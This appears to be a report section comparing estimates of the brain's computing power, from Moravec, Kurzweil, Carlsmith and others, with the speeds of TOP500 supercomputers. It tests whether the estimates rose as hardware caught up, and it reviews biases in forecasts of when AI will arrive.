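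### When computers passed each figure

The TOP500 list has ranked supercomputers twice a year since 1993 by how fast they solve a large system of linear equations. The table below uses those speeds and treats operations and instructions as if they were FLOPs.

| Figure | Author and year | First computer to reach it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | Moravec, 1974 | ASCI Red, 1997 | 23 years |
| 10^13 | Moravec, 1988 | Earth Simulator, 2002 | 14 years |
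| 10^14 | Moravec, 1998 | Blue Gene/L, 2005 | 7 years |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith, 2020 | Roadrunner, 2008 | 12 years before publication |
| 10^16 | Kurzweil, 2005 | K computer, 2011 | 6 years |
| 10^17 | Bostrom, 1998 | Summit, 2018 | 20 years |
| 10^18 | Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 (spiking network) | Frontier, 2022 | 14 years |
| 10^21 | Dettmers, 2015 | None yet | |

Yudkowsky's dialogue dates the first computer with 10^13 operations per second to 2008, but the Earth Simulator ran more than three times as fast in 2002. Moravec noted in 2004 that Virginia Tech had passed 10^13 by linking 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million.

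ASCI Red best fits the suspicion that the estimates rose as computers caught up. At the end of the 1970s, Moravec put the brain's computing power at 10^12 and thought a supercomputer could match it in about 20 years if people tried as hard as the weapons laboratories did. Intel built ASCI Red for Sandia, one of those laboratories, and the machine reached 10^12 in 1997, almost exactly on schedule. But by then Moravec had raised his figure to 10^13, and in 1998 he raised it to 10^14.

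China's LineShine leads the TOP500 list (2026) at 2.198×10^18 FLOP/s. It may not be the fastest computer in the world, because the list includes only systems whose owners submit results. Jimmy Goodrich, a technology policy specialist at the University of California, thinks LineShine would miss the top five if the largest cloud companies took part (Express Tribune, 2026).

### The ratio over time

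The ratios in the next table were calculated for this report, and no published source gives them. Each ratio is an author's estimate divided by the speed of the fastest listed computer of the same year. The 1974 speed is a nominal rating. TOP500 (1998) gives 1.338×10^12 FLOP/s for ASCI Red. The roadmap has no central estimate, so the 2008 row uses its figure for the computing power a spiking network needs.

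| Year | Author | Brain figure | Fastest computer, FLOP/s | Brain ÷ computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Moravec | 10^12 | 10^8 (STAR-100) | 10,000 |
| 1988 | Moravec | 10^13 | 2.1×10^9 (Cray Y-MP) | 4,700 |
| 1990 | Mead | 10^16 | 4×10^9 (VP2600) | 2,500,000 |
| 1992 | Kurzweil | 2×10^16 | 2×10^10 (SX-3) | 1,000,000 |
| 1998 | Moravec | 10^14 | 1.3×10^12 (ASCI Red) | 75 |
| 1998 | Bostrom | 10^17 | 1.3×10^12 (ASCI Red) | 75,000 |
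| 2005 | Kurzweil | 10^16 | 2.8×10^14 (Blue Gene/L) | 36 |
| 2008 | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^18 | 1.1×10^15 (Roadrunner) | 900 |
| 2012 | Kurzweil | 10^14 | 1.8×10^16 (Titan) | 0.006 |
| 2015 | Dettmers | 10^21 | 3.4×10^16 (Tianhe-2) | 30,000 |
| 2020 | Carlsmith | 10^15 | 4.4×10^17 (Fugaku) | 0.002 |
| 2026 | *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 10^16 | 2.2×10^18 (LineShine) | 0.005 |

The estimates did not keep pace with computers. The fastest computer in 2026 is 22 billion times faster than the fastest in 1974, while Moravec, the only author in the table who kept raising his estimate, raised it a hundredfold. To keep the brain 10,000 times ahead of the fastest computer, as it was in 1974, a 2026 estimate would have to be about 2×10^22. Three of the last four estimates are hundreds of times lower than the speed of the fastest computer of their year.

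The estimates still trend slightly upward. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all twelve figures rises by about 0.3 orders of magnitude for every order-of-magnitude increase in computer speed. But without Moravec's first two figures the slope drops to less than 0.1, and without Dettmers's as well it becomes slightly negative.

The ratio also depends on how the computer's speed is measured. On HPCG, another TOP500 test that moves much more data per calculation, LineShine scores 2.2×10^16 FLOP/s, a hundredth of its headline speed. That is close to the 2.4×10^16 that the CerebroSim brain simulation sustained on the same computer. Using the HPCG score, the ratio for 2026 is about 0.5, so the brain and the computer are roughly level. With low-precision arithmetic, which might be good enough for synapses, LineShine reaches 7.9×10^18, and the ratio falls to about 0.001.

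### Authors who changed their minds

The figures could rise if an author revised an old estimate, if new authors counted smaller parts of the brain, or if everyone adopted new values for the same inputs.

Moravec and Kurzweil are the main examples of a revised central value. Moravec raised his and Kurzweil lowered his. When Moravec raised his figure to 10^13 in 1988, the fastest computer was still almost 500 times too slow for his earlier figure, so the hardware put him under no pressure to raise it. The New York Review of Books described his new requirement as a thousand times the power of the best existing machines.

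Moravec revised his estimate in 1998 because neurons in the brain are larger than neurons in the retina, a reason that had nothing to do with computers. The timing looks more suspicious, because the supercomputer ASCI Red was by then within a factor of eight of his earlier estimate of 10^13. But Moravec was waiting for a cheap computer, and a personal computer of the time was about 100,000 times too slow.

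Kurzweil lowered his figure from 10^16 to 10^14 in 2012, the year after the K computer passed 10^16. Someone trying to keep the brain ahead of computers would have raised it. Kurzweil had predicted that cheap hardware would match the brain by the 2020s, so a low figure helped his case. An author's incentive to raise or lower an estimate depends on whether they want AI to be near or far off.

### New authors and finer detail

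Most of the very high figures came from people who had not published an estimate before. Thagard, Tuszynski and Dettmers published their first estimates between 2002 and 2015, while the fastest supercomputers went from 10^13 to above 10^16 FLOP/s. The roadmap's list of emulation levels dates from the same period. The timing fits the suspicion that estimates rose as computers caught up, and Thagard and Dettmers were answering people who expected machines to match the brain soon.

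Their arguments were about biology, though. Dettmers complained that Kurzweil had relied on the neuroscience of 2005 and never updated it. He supposed that knowledge of neuroscience doubles every year, in which case people in 2005 had about 0.1% of what they knew in 2015. Even if that were true, the estimate wouldn't necessarily have to rise, since researchers can also learn that a detail doesn't matter. Kurzweil had in fact made a new, lower estimate in 2012.

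Other newcomers argued for low figures. *On AI and Compute*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommended Moravec's 10^13 and Kurzweil's 10^16 because they are closer to the minimum needed to match the brain. This choice affected the post's forecasts. Using Kurzweil's figures, it forecast that AI training runs would pass 300 years' worth of human brain computation within about two and a half years.

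Carlsmith compared his estimates with current computers, including Fugaku, so he knew that his figure of 10^15 FLOP/s was far below what machines could already do. He found the arguments for numbers below his range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s stronger than the arguments for numbers above it, and put the chance that a machine would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. He also warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him probably leaned towards low requirements, which would have biased his figure downward.

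It can also be reasonable to raise an estimate because computers have caught up with it. If a machine reaches the supposed requirement but doesn't match human abilities, the requirement may have been too low. Cotra made this kind of argument from AlphaStar, but she used it to raise her lifetime anchor and did not change Carlsmith's figure for the brain itself. The inference is weak for a brain figure, because the machine may lack the right program rather than enough computing power.

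### What happened to the inputs

The assumed number of neurons went up. Von Neumann and Good used 10^10 in the 1940s and 1950s, as Freitas still did in 1996, but Moravec used 4×10^10 in 1976 and most writers in the 1990s used 10^11. Since 2009 the usual figure has been 86 billion, which is slightly lower.

The firing rates assumed in the estimates rose and then fell. Von Neumann assumed 10 impulses per second in 1949, and so did Merkle and Mead forty years later. In the 1990s, Kurzweil used 200 and Bostrom used 100, and Hall still started from 100 in 2007. AI Impacts later estimated that the average was probably below 2, and Carlsmith used 0.1 to 1.

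Raising the neuron count from 10^10 to 86 billion multiplies an estimate by 8.6. Lowering the firing rate from 100 to 1 divides it by 100, so together the two changes make it about 12 times smaller. The other inputs changed too, as the table shows for three calculations. For Carlsmith, it uses the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale.

| Input | Von Neumann, 1949 | Kurzweil, 1992 | Carlsmith, 2020 |
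|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^10 | 10^11 | 8.6×10^10 |
| Synapses counted per neuron | None (whole cells) | 1,000 | 3,700 |
| Events per second | 10 | 200 | 0.3 |
| Operations per event | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Product per second | 10^11 | 2×10^16 | 10^15 |

Kurzweil's estimate is 200,000 times von Neumann's. A factor of 1,000 comes from counting synapses instead of cells, 20 from a higher rate, and 10 from more neurons. Between Kurzweil and Carlsmith, extra synapses and arithmetic raised the estimate about 30-fold, but a lower firing rate cut it by a factor of more than 600.

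The reviewer of *Robot* was partly right. Neuroscientists found more going on inside each neuron, so estimators allowed more operations per impulse. But over the same period neuroscientists also learned that neurons fire far less often than most authors of the 1990s had assumed, and this changed the estimates more.

### Biases in forecasts of AI

Researchers have looked for a similar pattern in predicted dates. According to a saying called Platt's law, any forecast will put strong AI 30 years away. Scott Alexander checked this against well-known examples in *Biological Anchors*, a post written before his 2026 retrospective. Moravec in 1988 and Kurzweil in 2001 each chose a date 22 years ahead, and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who knew of the law, chose one exactly 30 years ahead.

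In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 95 predictions with dates to test the "Maes-Garreau law", the claim that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. For 55 predictions they could estimate when the predictor would die, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the expected death. But about a third of all the predictions were that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years.

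Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a spreadsheet column as showing whether each person was an expert, when it recorded how the person had arrived at a prediction. Moravec, Kurzweil and Good each appeared in both groups. When Armstrong re-sorted the predictors by field, 54% of artificial general intelligence researchers and 47% of futurists chose dates 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of other AI researchers. The lifetime test didn't use the misread column.

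AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* describes another test on a version of the same data. If people expected AI at the end of their own lives, as the law claims, older people would expect it sooner. The correlation between age and predicted waiting time was practically zero (−0.017). The law may hold better for uploading, which might save a person from death more directly. Pattie Maes, the MIT researcher it is partly named after, reportedly found that predictions of uploading matched the years in which the predictors would turn seventy, but nobody kept her data. In any case, someone who hopes to be uploaded has a motive to prefer a low estimate of the brain's computing power, since it implies an earlier date.

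A predicted date can also move back mostly for reasons other than a higher estimate of the brain's computing power. In 1974 Moravec thought a machine could match the brain in about ten years, but by 2004 he expected this around 2030, about 46 years later than he first predicted. He had raised his estimate a hundredfold, which accounts for only 7 to 13 years of the delay if computer power doubles every one to two years. Most of the rest came from assuming a $1,000 computer instead of an Apollo-scale project.

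### How much twelve figures can show

The sample of brain estimates is much smaller than the database of AI predictions and has some of the same faults. Half of the twelve figures in the table of ratios come from Moravec and Kurzweil. Many of the authors had read one another's work, and the figures measure different things, from matching human abilities to simulating single neurons.

Comparing only estimates made by the same method removes some of this unevenness. Multiplying the number of synapses by a firing rate gave about 10^16 in 1989 and 1990, 2×10^16 in 1992, 10^17 in 1998 and 10^15 in 2020. The 2020 estimate was a tenth of the 1990 one, although computers had become about 100 million times faster in between.

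Estimates scaled up from particular brain functions were 10^13 in 1988, 10^14 in 1998, 10^14 to 10^15 in 2005 and 10^15 in 2019. They rose a hundredfold while computers became about 70 million times faster, so they did not keep pace with computers. With so few estimates, the rise could reflect a tendency to stay above what computers could do, better knowledge of what the brain does, or which authors happened to publish. There are also too few to detect a drift as slow as tenfold every few decades.
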